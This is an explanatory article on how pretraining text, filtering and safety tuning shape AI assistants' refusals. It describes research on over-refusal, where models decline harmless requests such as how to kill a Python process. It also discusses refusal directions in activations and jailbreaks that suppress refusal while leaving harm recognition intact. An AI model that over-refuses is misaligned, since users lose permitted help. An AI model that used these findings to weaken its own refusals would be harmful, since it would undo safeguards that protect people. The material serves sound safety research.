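# How Refusals in Pretraining Text Shape the Way AI Assistants Refuse

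## What a refusal is and how assistants are trained

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Their developers train them to help with most requests and to turn some down, mainly requests for help with violence, crime or self-harm. A reply that turns down a request is a refusal. Developers teach refusal deliberately, late in training, through what they call safety tuning. By then the model has trained on trillions of words of web text, in which people, companies, fictional machines and earlier chatbots decline things in many different tones. The evidence conflicts on how much of an assistant's refusing comes from that text and how much its developers add afterwards, and some parts of the question have hardly been measured.

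Suppose a user asks how to make counterfeit banknotes. One model replies that it doesn't know how. Another apologises and cites guidelines that forbid it to help with anything illegal. A third explains that counterfeiting is a serious crime, then describes the security features a shopkeeper can use to spot a fake. None of the replies includes the instructions, but each gives a different reason, and only the third offers other information.

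*Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) divided refusals into those where the assistant cannot comply and those where it should not. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorted them more finely by the reason given: lack of ability, the provider's rules, the wrongness of the act, or no reason. The researchers put 200 harmful prompts to 16 models. Of the resulting refusals, 70% gave an ethical reason, 23% gave none, 6% cited rules and only 1% cited inability. The models differed widely. GPT-4o, one of the older models in the set, gave no reason in 92% of its refusals, while Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92%.

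### Four parts of a refusal

Web text could have shaped four separate things in the counterfeiting replies. The first and easiest to see is the wording, including the apology, the "I can't" and the offer of something else. The second is the decision to supply or withhold the instructions. The third is some recognition that counterfeiting does harm, which the decision presumably depends on. The fourth is the character each reply implies, whether a bungler, a clerk reciting policy or somebody with scruples. An assistant could get any one of these from its pretraining and the rest from its developers.

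The parts of a refusal can occur separately. Li and colleagues noticed that models sometimes announce a refusal and then do the task, or the reverse, so they judged each reply only by what it delivered. Recognizing harm and deciding to refuse can also occur separately inside the model. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and researchers can push these in a chosen direction and watch the output change. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* describes two such directions. Pushing along one leads a model to treat harmless instructions as harmful. Pushing along the other, the refusal direction that *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) had identified, tends to produce a refusal without changing the model's assessment of harm. Some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety tuning) weaken the refusal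 signal without removing the harm signal.

Character is harder to identify, and the best clue is probably the reason a model gives for refusing. A reply that cites guidelines places responsibility with the company, while one that calls the act wrong presents the judgement as the speaker's own.

### From web text to assistant

Training starts with pretraining. Software splits a huge text collection into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token at each position. Training then adjusts the model to make the actual next token more probable. This procedure has no special rules for requests or harm. If forum users usually answer a certain kind of question with "sorry, no idea", the model learns to predict that answer.

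To write, the model draws one token at a time, and every token it has written affects the ones after it. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, split the probability of a response to a prompt *x* into an opening *c* and a continuation *y*:

p(c, y | x) = p(c | x) · p(y | x, c)

Once a reply has begun with "I'm sorry, but", a refusal is likely to follow, almost regardless of the request. Later training can therefore change how often a model refuses by making such openings more or less common, or by changing what follows them.

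This first phase produces a base model, which continues text and does not necessarily answer requests. Given the counterfeiting request, it may write an answer, a second question or the rest of an imaginary forum thread.

Many developers now add midtraining, a shorter run on selected text, between pretraining and the assistant stages. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any intermediate phase that is smaller and more specialised than pretraining but larger than what follows. Olmo 3 is a good example because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, released the data for every stage. According to Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, the model was trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens in pretraining and then 100 billion in midtraining, followed by a stretch of long documents.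 The midtraining mix contained web pages, code, mathematics and instruction data, including 1.1 billion tokens of example dialogues from an earlier assistant project, Tulu 3, with the special markers replaced with blank lines. These dialogues were less than 0.02% of all the text the model had been trained on by then, but they came near the end. A "base" model of this kind has therefore already been trained on assistant dialogues, which complicates any claim about what it learned from the web.

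Post-training is all the training that comes after the base model. According to *Tulu 3* (2024), the early recipe had two steps, instruction tuning and then preference tuning. Developers have since moved to several rounds and a mixture of methods. Instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning, still trains the model to predict the next token, but on requests paired with example answers. For some harmful requests, the example answer is a refusal. A small number of these examples can be enough. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 safety examples. Their version of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, then complied with 2% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard test set.

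Preference optimization uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better. The most common form, direct preference optimization, widens the gap in probability between the better answer and the worse one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. When the better answer to a harmful prompt is a refusal, the model becomes more likely to refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. The score can target refusals directly. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026), the reward on harmless prompts averages a general helpfulness score with a second model's verdict on whether the reply was a refusal. Safety tuning is therefore more a part of each of these methods than a separate stage.

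### How researchers count refusals

A simple way to identify refusals is to search for set phrases. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) counts a reply as a refusal if its first 300 characters contain any of ten patterns, including "I cannot" and "I'm sorry". *Think Before Refusal* (2025) uses a longer list that includes "I don't" and "an AI language model".

Lists like these flag some helpful answers and miss some refusals. A helpful answer may contain "I don't", which is one reason *Think Before Refusal* adds human review. Li and colleagues quote a refusal by Claude Opus 4.6 that opens "I'm not going to help with this", which matches none of the listed phrases. They also found apologies in more than 90% of refusals by OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024, but in only 0–4% by early 2026, so a list built around "sorry" would miss most of the newer refusals.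 Phrase lists work even less well on base models, which have no consistent style of refusing.

Phrase matching is more reliable when every model in a comparison has had the same fine-tuning. Lu and colleagues rescored their models' replies with *WildGuard* (2024), a classifier trained to judge refusal by meaning, and the two methods agreed on 97–99% of them. The average difference between the two models they most wanted to compare shrank only from 9.3 to 8.2 points.

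Classifiers have a different problem, because someone must first decide what counts as a refusal. Reuter and Schulze (2023), in *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, labelled 1,706 ChatGPT replies by hand, expecting two categories but ending with eight. These included replies that answered a more acceptable question than the one asked and replies that disclaimed an answer before giving it. They merged most of the categories into "complied" and "refused" and trained classifiers on the result. One based on a neural language model reached 96.5% accuracy, against 90.6% for a simpler one that used only words and short phrases. Surface wording was evidently enough to classify most replies correctly, at least for ChatGPT in 2023.

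Most recent work uses another large language model to classify replies, but this still requires deciding what counts as a refusal. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) counts a reply that offers only alternatives as a full refusal, which would include the counterfeiting reply that explains how to spot a fake note. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* would put the same reply at step two of its five-step severity scale, "soft/partial refusal". Refusal rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare, even when each judge applies its own rules reliably.

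Automatic judges also vary in reliability. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), native speakers checked an automatic judge in five Indian languages. Their agreement with the judge, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect, 0 is chance level), was at least 0.85 in four languages and 0.56 in Telugu, where four prompts accounted for most of the disagreements. Judges are also safety-tuned models themselves, and Li and colleagues lost 0.5% of their responses because the judge refused to classify them.

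Neither method can distinguish a refusal from a true statement of inability. *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, calls a reply an "incompetent refusal" if it declines by claiming not to understand or to be unable to comply. But when a small base model writes that it doesn't know how to forge banknotes, the statement may be true.

### Over-refusal

A model can also over-refuse, which means rejecting a harmless request, usually because it resembles a harmful one. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a programmer who asks how to kill a Python process, meaning how to stop a running program written in the Python programming language. The mistake shows what the decision depends on, which here is apparently the word "kill" rather than the meaning of the question.

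Kim and Kim traced part of the problem to wording. They divided the refusals in a safety-tuning dataset into a boilerplate statement ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") and a rationale that explains what is wrong with the request, then trained copies of the same base models on different combinations. When trained on both parts, Llama-3.1-8B answered only 39% of the harmless but alarming-looking questions in a test set called XSTest. It declined, for example, to explain how to blow up a balloon. When trained on rationales alone, it answered 71%. Its compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% on AdvBench but rose from 2% to 6% on a second test set. Keeping both parts but moving the boilerplate to the end of the reply raised the XSTest figure from 39% to 60%. Kim and Kim conclude that models learn to associate a stock phrase with surface features of the prompts it appears with.

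If that is right, the wording and the decision are less separate than the four-part division suggests, and a template learned from the web could affect what a model refuses as well as how. However, these were small models with a few hundred safety examples. The older tests are now largely too easy for commercial assistants. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on ten public prompt collections and found the classic over-refusal sets close to saturated, so they barely distinguish one model from another.

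### Two hypotheses

The selection hypothesis, as it may be called, is that pretraining supplies the templates and characters, and safety tuning selects among them. *Base LLMs Refuse Too* describes fine-tuning as often strengthening refusal circuitry that the base model already has. The persona selection model applies the same idea to the assistant's whole character. The rival construction hypothesis is that safety tuning builds refusal largely from scratch. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) argues for a version of it in which a model learns to represent moral content during pretraining but acquires the refusal mechanism, "a fresh post-training construction", only later.

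The two views make different predictions about base models. If safety tuning selects existing behaviour, a base model should already refuse harmful requests more often than harmless ones, and in forms recognisably similar to a finished assistant's. If safety tuning builds new behaviour, base-model refusals should be rare, indiscriminate or different in kind. It is hard to find a base model that can settle the matter. Commenters on the LessWrong post pointed out that Qwen2's developers had included instruction data and text written by earlier Qwen models in its pretraining data, and that Google had filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's. A refusal from such a model might come from the web, from another chatbot or from the filter. Models trained before ChatGPT's release provide clearer evidence, but they are also less capable.

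Selection predicts that an assistant's refusal direction should have a close counterpart in its base model, and construction predicts that it should not. Reblitz-Richardson compared the two models' refusal directions in Olmo 3 using the cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The result was 0.155, which is above chance but indicates only a faint precursor in the base model. The directions that carry moral content had a cosine of about 0.76 between the same two models. On these figures, selection is right about the recognition of harm and construction is right about the decision to refuse.

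Safety tuning can work with only 256 examples, which is consistent with either selecting a refusal behavior learned in pretraining or building a new one. So few examples could hardly teach a model what harm is, which suggests selection. But if the model already represents harm, and refusal depends on a single direction added to that representation, building it may not take many examples either.

The most direct test is to change the pretraining corpus, because that alters the supposed cause. Under selection, editing the pretraining text should change the finished assistant's refusals even if post-training stays identical, whereas under construction the identical post-training should remove the difference. Wang and colleagues have shown the first pattern for mathematical reasoning. When they made a base model begin its answers with a full stop, a blank line and "Okay", its accuracy on a set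 of maths problems rose from 42% to 78%, about the level that reinforcement learning reached. They found that reinforcement learning worked largely by making that opening more likely. After they replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout the midtraining data and retrained, accuracy with "Chicken" as the opening rose from 2.4% to 37.2%. They also report that different openings lead a base model to refuse or comply, in line with different types of training document, but the word-swapping experiment tested only reasoning.

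To study refusals, Lu and colleagues trained six copies of one partly trained model on different text for the last 500 million tokens of pretraining, then put all six through the same post-training. After supervised fine-tuning, the copies refused at nearly the same rate, as the construction hypothesis would predict. But in the next stage, preference optimization for helpfulness reduced refusals much faster in some copies than in others.

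## Refusing text in web corpora

If pretraining shapes refusals, it does so through text in the corpus, most of which comes from the web. Open projects usually get web text from Common Crawl, a non-profit that has been copying public pages since 2007 and releases a new snapshot every month or two. The April 2024 snapshot alone held 2.7 billion pages, according to *FineWeb*, Hugging Face's 2024 account of turning 96 snapshots into an open training set of 15 trillion tokens. The snapshots include people turning down invitations, companies listing what they forbid, and chatbots declining to write malware. Of these, researchers have mainly measured the chatbot text.

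### How people say no

Linguists have a standard inventory of the parts of a refusal. Beebe, Takahashi and Uliss-Weltz drew it up in 1990, after asking Japanese and American speakers of English how they would turn down requests, invitations, offers and suggestions. Reichl (2018), in *Refusals in Early Modern English drama texts*, reprints the full list. The list separates direct refusals ("no", "I can't", "I won't") from indirect ones, such as an apology or an excuse, and from adjuncts like "I'd love to", which soften a refusal but don't refuse by themselves.

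People tend to combine several of these parts in one refusal. CARLA, a language-teaching centre at the University of Minnesota, gives the example of an employee whose boss asks them to stay until nine in the evening. The employee says they would really like to but can't, apologizes, mentions having plans, and repeats that they can't stay.

An assistant's stock phrases fit the same inventory without much forcing:

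| Part of the refusal | What a person might say | What an assistant might write |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | "I feel terrible" | "I'm sorry" |
| Inability or unwillingness | "I can't", "I won't" | "I can't help with that" |
| Excuse or reason | "I have a headache" | "As an AI language model" |
| Alternative | "Why don't you ask someone else?" | Advice on spotting fake banknotes |
| Principle | "I never do business with friends" | "I don't assist with illegal activity" |
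| Criticism of the request | "That's a terrible idea!" | "Counterfeiting is a serious crime" |

"I can't" and "I won't" share a row because the inventory puts them in one category. People often say "I can't" as a polite way of saying "I won't". A model that learned from such exchanges could learn to decline by saying "I can't" even when it is able to do what was asked. That would explain why an assistant claims to be unable to write something it could easily write, though nobody has tested this.

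According to Reichl's summary of the 1990 findings, Americans who turn down a request typically combine regret with an excuse, often adding thanks or a kind word. This is close to the older assistant template of an apology, a statement of inability and a reason. Li and colleagues found that recent assistants have largely dropped the apology. People on the web presumably kept apologising, so that change probably came from the developers.

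Assistants and call-centre staff refuse in similar ways. Both thank you for your message, regret that they can't do what you want, and point you somewhere else. A popular explanation is that assistants learned this from customer-service scripts, but no study seems to have traced an assistant's refusals back to customer-service text. Most service conversations take place on the phone, by email or in a chat window behind a login. Common Crawl collects only publicly accessible pages, and Pew Research Center, which has sampled its snapshots, warns that sites with paywalls or logins are probably underrepresented. The customer-service text that is public includes support forums, companies' replies to bad reviews, and websites that offer template letters. How much of any corpus these make up is unknown.

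A model can also pick up service language after pretraining. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), which proposes a way to make a model forget selected information, includes a list of ready-made refusals, one of which begins "Thank you for reaching out, but I must decline". That wording presumably comes from service emails, but a model trained on the list would learn it from fine-tuning. A service-desk tone in a finished assistant is therefore weak evidence about its pretraining.

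Researchers have tools that can count refusal phrases in training corpora, but there seems to be no published table of such counts. In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built software that can count and search text across more than 35 terabytes, and ran sixteen analyses on ten training corpora. They looked at duplicates, toxic language and personal data, among other things, but not at refusals. A later search engine, infini-gram, can count any string in corpora of trillions of tokens, and could look up "I'm sorry, but I can't" in minutes.

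Lists of the most frequent phrases don't show how common refusals are, because human refusals vary too much in wording to appear on them. *The Pile* (2021), which describes an early open training set, includes a count of every 13-word string in Common Crawl. Rows of dashes came first, with 11 million occurrences. Standard text from forum software appeared around 180,000 times, and the thousandth most common string appeared about 20,000 times.

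Reichl faced the same problem with much smaller corpora. Refusals rarely follow a fixed form, so corpus software can't find them automatically, which is probably why nobody had studied their history in English. Reichl searched ten comedies by hand and found 284 exchanges containing a refusal. Reading the exchanges also captures the request that came before each refusal. A refusal is by definition a reply, so even a perfect phrase count means little without that request.

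Counting refusals in a corpus can't confirm the common guess that base models say they don't know how to do something because "sorry, I don't know how" is such a frequent answer online. Such answers may well be frequent, but for the guess to be right, they would have to be frequent after harmful requests in particular, or after text the model treats as similar.

### Rules and notices

In one of Reichl's comedies, dating from between 1720 and 1760, a constable refuses a request by saying "I can't do't; my Orders are positive." Websites have since produced large amounts of text that cites rules. Terms of use, community guidelines and moderation notices name forbidden subjects, many of which assistants also refuse: weapons, fraud, self-harm and sexual material. These documents also supply phrases such as "violates our policies".

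A content policy is not a refusal, however, because it sets out rules for everyone in advance rather than responding to a particular request. A model that predicts such pages well has learned their vocabulary and the subjects they cover, but it still has to learn to use them in response to a request. Moderation notices are closer to refusals, because "we removed your post for breaking rule 4" responds to something a particular person did.

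The evidence that this material reaches training corpora is mostly indirect. *Privacy at Scale* (2020) describes a collection of privacy policies for which candidate pages were found by filtering the web addresses in Common Crawl's May 2019 snapshot. Websites tend to link to their privacy and content policies from the bottom of the same page, so a crawler that reaches one will often reach the other. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) examines repeated phrases in web text paired with translations. For the languages with the most data, the most common phrases on the English side came from hotel pages and legal notices.

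Elazar and colleagues found something similar in OSCAR, another web corpus. Its most repeated document, with 1.8 million copies, was a notice that visitors must register before logging in. They also found that many duplicated documents were automatic messages blocking the crawler from a site. Corpora therefore contained automated refusals long before ChatGPT, though blocking a download has little in common with refusing to answer a question about banknotes.

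Developers remove much of this text before training. Hugging Face compared Common Crawl's plain text with text it had extracted from the original pages. For one 2019 snapshot, Common Crawl's version had about 254 billion tokens and Hugging Face's had about 200 billion. Many of the extra tokens were menus and other boilerplate, where a short notice would usually appear.

The next step removes near-copies. Hugging Face's software reduces each page to 112 numbers, arranged in 14 groups of eight, and treats two pages as duplicates if all eight numbers match in any group. For two pages with similarity *s*, on a scale from 0 to 1, the chance of a match is:

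1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

Many sites adapt their terms of use from a shared template. The deduplication software would catch a pair of such pages 98.8% of the time if their similarity were 0.85, but only 56% of the time if it were 0.7. Hugging Face also deduplicated each snapshot separately, because removing duplicates across all of them at once had made the resulting models worse. A policy page that stayed unchanged for years could therefore survive once in every snapshot that included it. The corpus probably has few short notices and a fair number of long policy documents, but that is an inference from how the software works.

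If policy pages influence assistants, they seem to affect which subjects assistants refuse more than the reasons they give. Few of the refusals in Li and colleagues' sample cited rules. Like service language, rule-citing can come from fine-tuning. Several of the ready-made refusals in *Distinguishable Deletion* include the phrase "due to copyright/privacy policies" or something close to it.

### Chatbot transcripts

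The best-known refusal to cite a company's rules came from Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which cited the rules of OpenAI. In December 2023, while xAI was rolling out Grok to paying users of X, one of them asked it to modify some malware. Grok declined, saying the request "goes against OpenAI's use case policy", Thalen reported in *Elon Musk's Grok AI accused of ripping off ChatGPT*. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and had no part in Grok. The Hindu described another case, in which Grok told a user to contact OpenAI's support team.

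Igor Babuschkin, who worked on Grok at xAI, said the web was full of ChatGPT outputs and that xAI had accidentally picked some up when training on web data. He called the problem very rare, said it had come as a huge surprise, and promised that future versions wouldn't have it. He also said xAI had used no OpenAI code.

That last assurance doesn't rule out the main alternative, which is that xAI fine-tuned Grok on example answers written by ChatGPT, knowingly or through someone else's dataset. Doing so wouldn't have required any code from OpenAI. The refusal is consistent with either explanation. Fine-tuning seems the easier way to produce it, since a few hundred examples can establish a way of refusing, whereas a phrase from the web is only one of many ways of declining in the pretraining data. But if xAI gave Grok few refusals of its own to imitate, the model might have refused the way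 chatbots did in its pretraining data, which in late 2023 would very often have been in ChatGPT's wording.

*FineWeb* offers an early measurement of ChatGPT output on the web. No reliable way to detect such text existed, so Hugging Face tracked seven expressions that ChatGPT often used: "delve", "as a large language model", "it's important to note", "rich tapestry", "intertwined", "certainly!" and "dive into". Their combined frequency stayed roughly level up to the snapshot labelled 2023-14, from spring 2023, and then rose steeply.

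Hugging Face pointed out that this proxy is imperfect because people use these expressions too, and much of ChatGPT's output contains none of them. It is even weaker for refusals, since only "as a large language model" has much to do with declining, and ChatGPT used to begin compliant replies with "certainly!" The measure supports Babuschkin's claim about timing, but it can't show how many refusals Grok could have learned from.

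Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, ran a detector called Open Pangram on 490,000 English-language pages from Common Crawl. In July 2026, 10% of pages showed significant signs of AI authorship. Among pages published after ChatGPT's release, over a third did, but this estimate is based only on the 10% to 15% of pages that have a publication date, which may not be typical.

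In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimated a much higher overall figure, with 24% of pages containing AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. Their estimate was based on 5.1 million pages in all languages. They also used Open Pangram, with a second detector for English pages, but corrected for the detectors' mistakes. They used pages from before 2022 to estimate how often a detector flags human writing, and labelled test texts to estimate how often it misses AI writing. They also weighted the results to match the full crawl. These differences in method may explain much of the gap. Differences in language don't explain it, because Visokay and colleagues found AI text to be more common in English than in other languages.

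Their growth rates allow a rough answer to the question about Grok. The share of pages with AI text rose by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. Working backwards from 24% gives roughly one page in twenty with AI text at the end of 2023. That is a lot of pages but a small share of the web, and most of them were probably articles and marketing copy. The pattern in 2026 is consistent with this. AI text was most common on the least-linked sites (27.5% of pages), which belong largely to small businesses, local organisations and private individuals, and least common on the most-linked ones (11.6%).

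AI-text detectors respond to style, so they count a roofing contractor's AI-written home page the same as a pasted conversation in which ChatGPT refuses something. Refusals probably get onto the web mainly because people post ones they find funny or annoying, or publish a chatbot's output without reading it. Even specialists publish output they haven't read. *Sure! Here's a short and concise title for your paper* (2025) searched for leftover chatbot remarks in a benchmark of texts collected for testing AI detectors, and flagged 20,325 of 56,000 entries as potentially contaminated. Many of the remarks were harmless, such as "Here is" or a similar opening, which appeared in 94.7% of the texts written by Claude. But some entries contained refusals, including statements that the writer was only a language model.

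These refusals make up a small part of a corpus, even by a generous estimate. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) used a keyword filter designed to catch nearly all text that mentions AI, even if that meant more false positives. It flagged 9.3% of a pretraining corpus, and most text about AI doesn't show a chatbot refusing a request.

Researchers have also looked for signs of chatbot text in training data by asking models who made them. In *Just Ask* (2026), 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer, most often OpenAI. *STEMMA* (Krishna and Jain, 2026) asked 16 models indirectly, hiding the question in stories, puzzles and pictures and following up when the answer was vague. The share of conversations in which a model plainly claimed a false identity ranged from 0% to 82%. The false claims mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

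Web text alone is a poor explanation for these mistakes. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) linked claims of an OpenAI origin to the many references to OpenAI in training data, while *Just Ask* attributes the mistakes to fine-tuning data drawn from the leading labs' models. Krishna and Jain found that plain false claims fell from 61% to 11% between Kimi K2.5 and K2.6, and from 74% to 14% between Qwen3.5-Plus and Qwen3.6-Plus. AI text on the web was increasing over the same period, so if it were causing the mistakes, newer models should have made more of them, unless their developers had trained them not to, as Krishna and Jain suspect. A model that names itself correctly could still have learned to refuse from ChatGPT, because correcting the name needn't change the refusals.

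### What filtering leaves

Developers filter web crawls before training on them, and the filters change which refusals remain. One of the oldest filters is a word blocklist. C4, a dataset built from a single 2019 snapshot and still common in training mixtures years later, excludes every page that contains a listed word. This removes some requests for forbidden material, along with any replies. It may also remove some policies that forbid such material, since a detailed list of prohibited sexual content is likely to contain a blocklisted word.

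Quality filters remove much more text. To build an educational version of FineWeb, Hugging Face had a Llama model score about half a million pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, then trained a small classifier to predict those scores. Keeping only pages that scored 3 or more removed 92% of the text. Textbook chapters pass this filter easily, but it probably removes arguments about refunds and apologies for missing a party.

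Another widely used filter, the classifier behind the DCLM dataset, favours text that resembles chatbot conversations. According to *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025), it was trained to recognise text similar to a reference collection made up mostly of GPT-4 conversations. It uses individual words and pairs of neighbouring words, so it is sensitive to phrasing. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) reports that the web pages used to train OLMo 2, a predecessor of Olmo 3, were the top 10% of a cleaned crawl as ranked by this classifier.

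Ettinger and colleagues built a similar classifier for Olmo 3. Its positive examples included a large set of synthetic dialogues and WildChat, a collection of a million real conversations between users and ChatGPT. They then sorted pages by score within each topic and repeated the highest-scoring ones. In their example, they drop the bottom 40% of pages and include the top 5% seven times.

A page that reads like ChatGPT is thus more likely to get into the corpus, and may be included several times. It is less clear whether this makes refusals more likely to be included. Real ChatGPT conversations contain some refusals, so the classifier could have learned to favour their wording, but a page containing only an apology has little else to raise its score. Nobody seems to have compared the frequency of refusals before and after one of these filters, although this would be easy to do because both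 versions of several corpora are public.

Filters can affect refusals even when they remove no refusing text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), researchers removed medical tokens from the pretraining data of small models, then fine-tuned the models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The filtered models refused health questions substantially more often than models trained on the full corpus and given the same fine-tuning, so the difference came from the pretraining data. Filtering out text about weapons could similarly make a model learn to refuse weapons questions more readily, though the experiment covered only medicine.

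Developers also add text. Sources that Ettinger and colleagues label synthetic made up about 58% of Olmo 3's midtraining data. Most of this was mathematics, code and quiz questions, which offer few occasions for refusing, and other companies' chat models wrote or rewrote much of it. The dialogues from *Tulu 3* are an exception because they come from a fine-tuning mixture that, according to *Genesis Steering* (2026), includes three collections of safety examples: WildGuardMix, WildJailbreak and CoCoNot. *WildGuard* describes the training part of WildGuardMix as 86,759 items, of which 37,976 pair a prompt with a response, with the responses chosen to cover many kinds of refusal.

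Ettinger and colleagues drew their midtraining sample from an expanded version of that mixture, which included examples the Tulu 3 team had left out of the final release. Unless the sampling skipped the safety collections, the Olmo 3 base model was trained to predict refusals prepared for safety tuning. If it later declines to explain how to forge a banknote, it may be repeating one of those examples rather than a pattern learned from web text.

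## How models respond to harmful requests before safety tuning

A base model has had no safety tuning, so if it refuses a harmful request, it must have learned to refuse from its pretraining or midtraining text. Researchers commonly assumed that base models didn't refuse such requests. The 2024 LessWrong post that introduced the term "incompetent refusal" tested this assumption on three base models: Google's Gemma 2 9B, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Meta's LLaMA 1 7B. The last part of each model's name gives its number of parameters in billions.

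The experimenters gave each base model and its chat version the same 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public test set. They used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. They counted a reply as a refusal if it opened with a stock refusal phrase, and they also read through replies as a check. On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests and the chat versions 90%.

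The selection hypothesis predicts that a model will refuse harmful requests more often than harmless ones, so the 48% doesn't confirm it by itself. A model that refused at random, or because it couldn't follow instructions, would refuse harmless requests about as often as harmful ones.

The 48% is also hard to interpret because greedy decoding gives only one reply per request. It is the share of requests for which the most probable opening led to a refusal, and it doesn't show how probable that opening was. A model that would refuse every request 60% of the time if it sampled its tokens at random could score 100% with greedy decoding, while a model that would refuse 40% of the time could score zero. A small change in the prompt can therefore change the measured rate a lot. The experimenters advised readers not to put much weight on the exact rates.

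### Models trained before ChatGPT

Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 both came out after ChatGPT, and many of their refusals read like a chatbot's. LLaMA 1 is a better test of what a model can learn from older web text, because Meta collected all of its web pages before November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. LLaMA 1 still refused about half of the harmful requests, but its refusals were often short and blunt. Many were incompetent refusals, in which it claimed to be confused or unable to help. Its chat version, Vicuna, gave long moral explanations instead. The refusal direction also transferred less well between these two models than between the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5.

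The missing ChatGPT text is one possible reason for the difference in style. Another is that LLaMA 1 was a weaker model, which sometimes only repeated the instruction. But size alone can't explain the difference, because the Qwen model had about one-fourteenth as many parameters and still sounded like a chatbot.

Early models other than LLaMA 1 also refuse. In a later edit, the experimenters noted that Qi and colleagues had already found refusals in the base versions of Llama 2 7B (whose training text ended in September 2022) and the first Gemma.

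One reader suspected that the developers had quietly given their "base" models some safety tuning, and suggested testing Pythia, whose training data is public. A follow-up in the comments tested Pythia 12B, which was trained on the Pile, a corpus that predates ChatGPT. When the prompt added only the labels "User" and "Assistant" to each request, Pythia refused 13% of harmful requests and often produced nonsense. It refused 100% when the prompt also included Vicuna's usual short introduction, which describes a curious user and an artificial intelligence assistant who gives helpful, detailed and polite answers.

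The description doesn't mention safety, harm or refusing. If anything it encourages helpfulness, yet with it Pythia went from refusing harmful requests occasionally to refusing 100% of them. Many of the new refusals were incompetent, however, and without a refusal rate for harmless requests, we can't tell whether Pythia was responding to harm or declining everything. The result does show how much a base model's refusals depend on who the prompt says is speaking. LLaMA 1 refused half of the requests without the same description, which the experimenters had removed to keep the model from picking up cues from it.

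### Competing explanations

Readers of the post proposed several reasons why a base model would refuse. One is that its training data includes ChatGPT's refusals from the web. That can't be the whole explanation, since LLaMA 1 and Pythia refused without any ChatGPT output in their training data, but it could explain why newer base models refuse in a chatbot's style.

Another reader suggested Google's filtering of Gemma 2's training data as an explanation for the model's refusals. Removing replies that comply with harmful requests makes refusals a larger share of those that remain. The reader later withdrew this as the main explanation because LLaMA 1 refused too. Filtering could still raise the refusal rate in newer models, as it did in the experiment that removed medical text from small models' training data.

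Instruction data is a third possible explanation, especially for Qwen. The documentation that readers cited describes Qwen2, so it is only indirect evidence about its predecessor, Qwen 1.5, the model in the post. In the post, Qwen 1.5's base model responded fluently when given the special markers of its chat version's template, whereas Gemma 2 mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense when given its own. A base model that replies fluently inside a chat template was probably trained on that template or something close to it.

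The simplest explanation, which requires no special data, is that a base model predicts what comes next, and people expect an assistant to decline a harmful instruction. One reader remarked that a base model would probably predict a "henchman" to be much less scrupulous than an "assistant". Another thought it far from obvious that a refusal should come next, and wondered whether explicit refusals are more common online than in real life. One experimenter favoured the guess that "I don't know how to" is a very common answer on the internet, which would fit LLaMA 1's incompetent refusals.

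The label "assistant" may also have affected the original experiment. Gemma 2's official template labels the reply "model", but the experimenters changed the label to "assistant" to get sensible output from the base version. If the word itself makes refusals more likely, this change raised Gemma 2's measured refusal rate.

Researchers could test most of these explanations separately. To test the effect of the role, they could change the label from "assistant" to "henchman" and give the same model the same requests, which requires no training. To test the effect of chatbot text, they would need to train two models on the same corpus, with chatbot transcripts removed from one copy. A similar pair could test the effect of filtering. For instruction data, they could compare a checkpoint (a saved copy of a model partway through training) from just before midtraining with one from just after. Each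 test would also need to include harmless requests, to distinguish a change that makes the model more sensitive to harm from one that makes it decline everything.

Evidence so far from early models suggests that ordinary web text is enough to make a base model sometimes decline harmful requests. Chatbot text and instruction data seem to affect how models refuse more than whether they refuse.

### Why other studies found few refusals

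In an appendix, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* states flatly that base models do not refuse harmful requests. It gives no refusal rate, because the statement is background to a comparison of activations. In that comparison, the researchers put nothing before the instruction and only a line break after it. They note that a base model given a bare question is likely to write another question, which is neither a refusal nor an answer.

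The appendix and the LessWrong post can both be right, because base models may refuse half of all harmful requests in one format and almost none in another. A bare request looks like the start of a document, which could be a list of similar requests. Speaker labels indicate that a reply comes next, and a description of the assistant narrows down who is replying.

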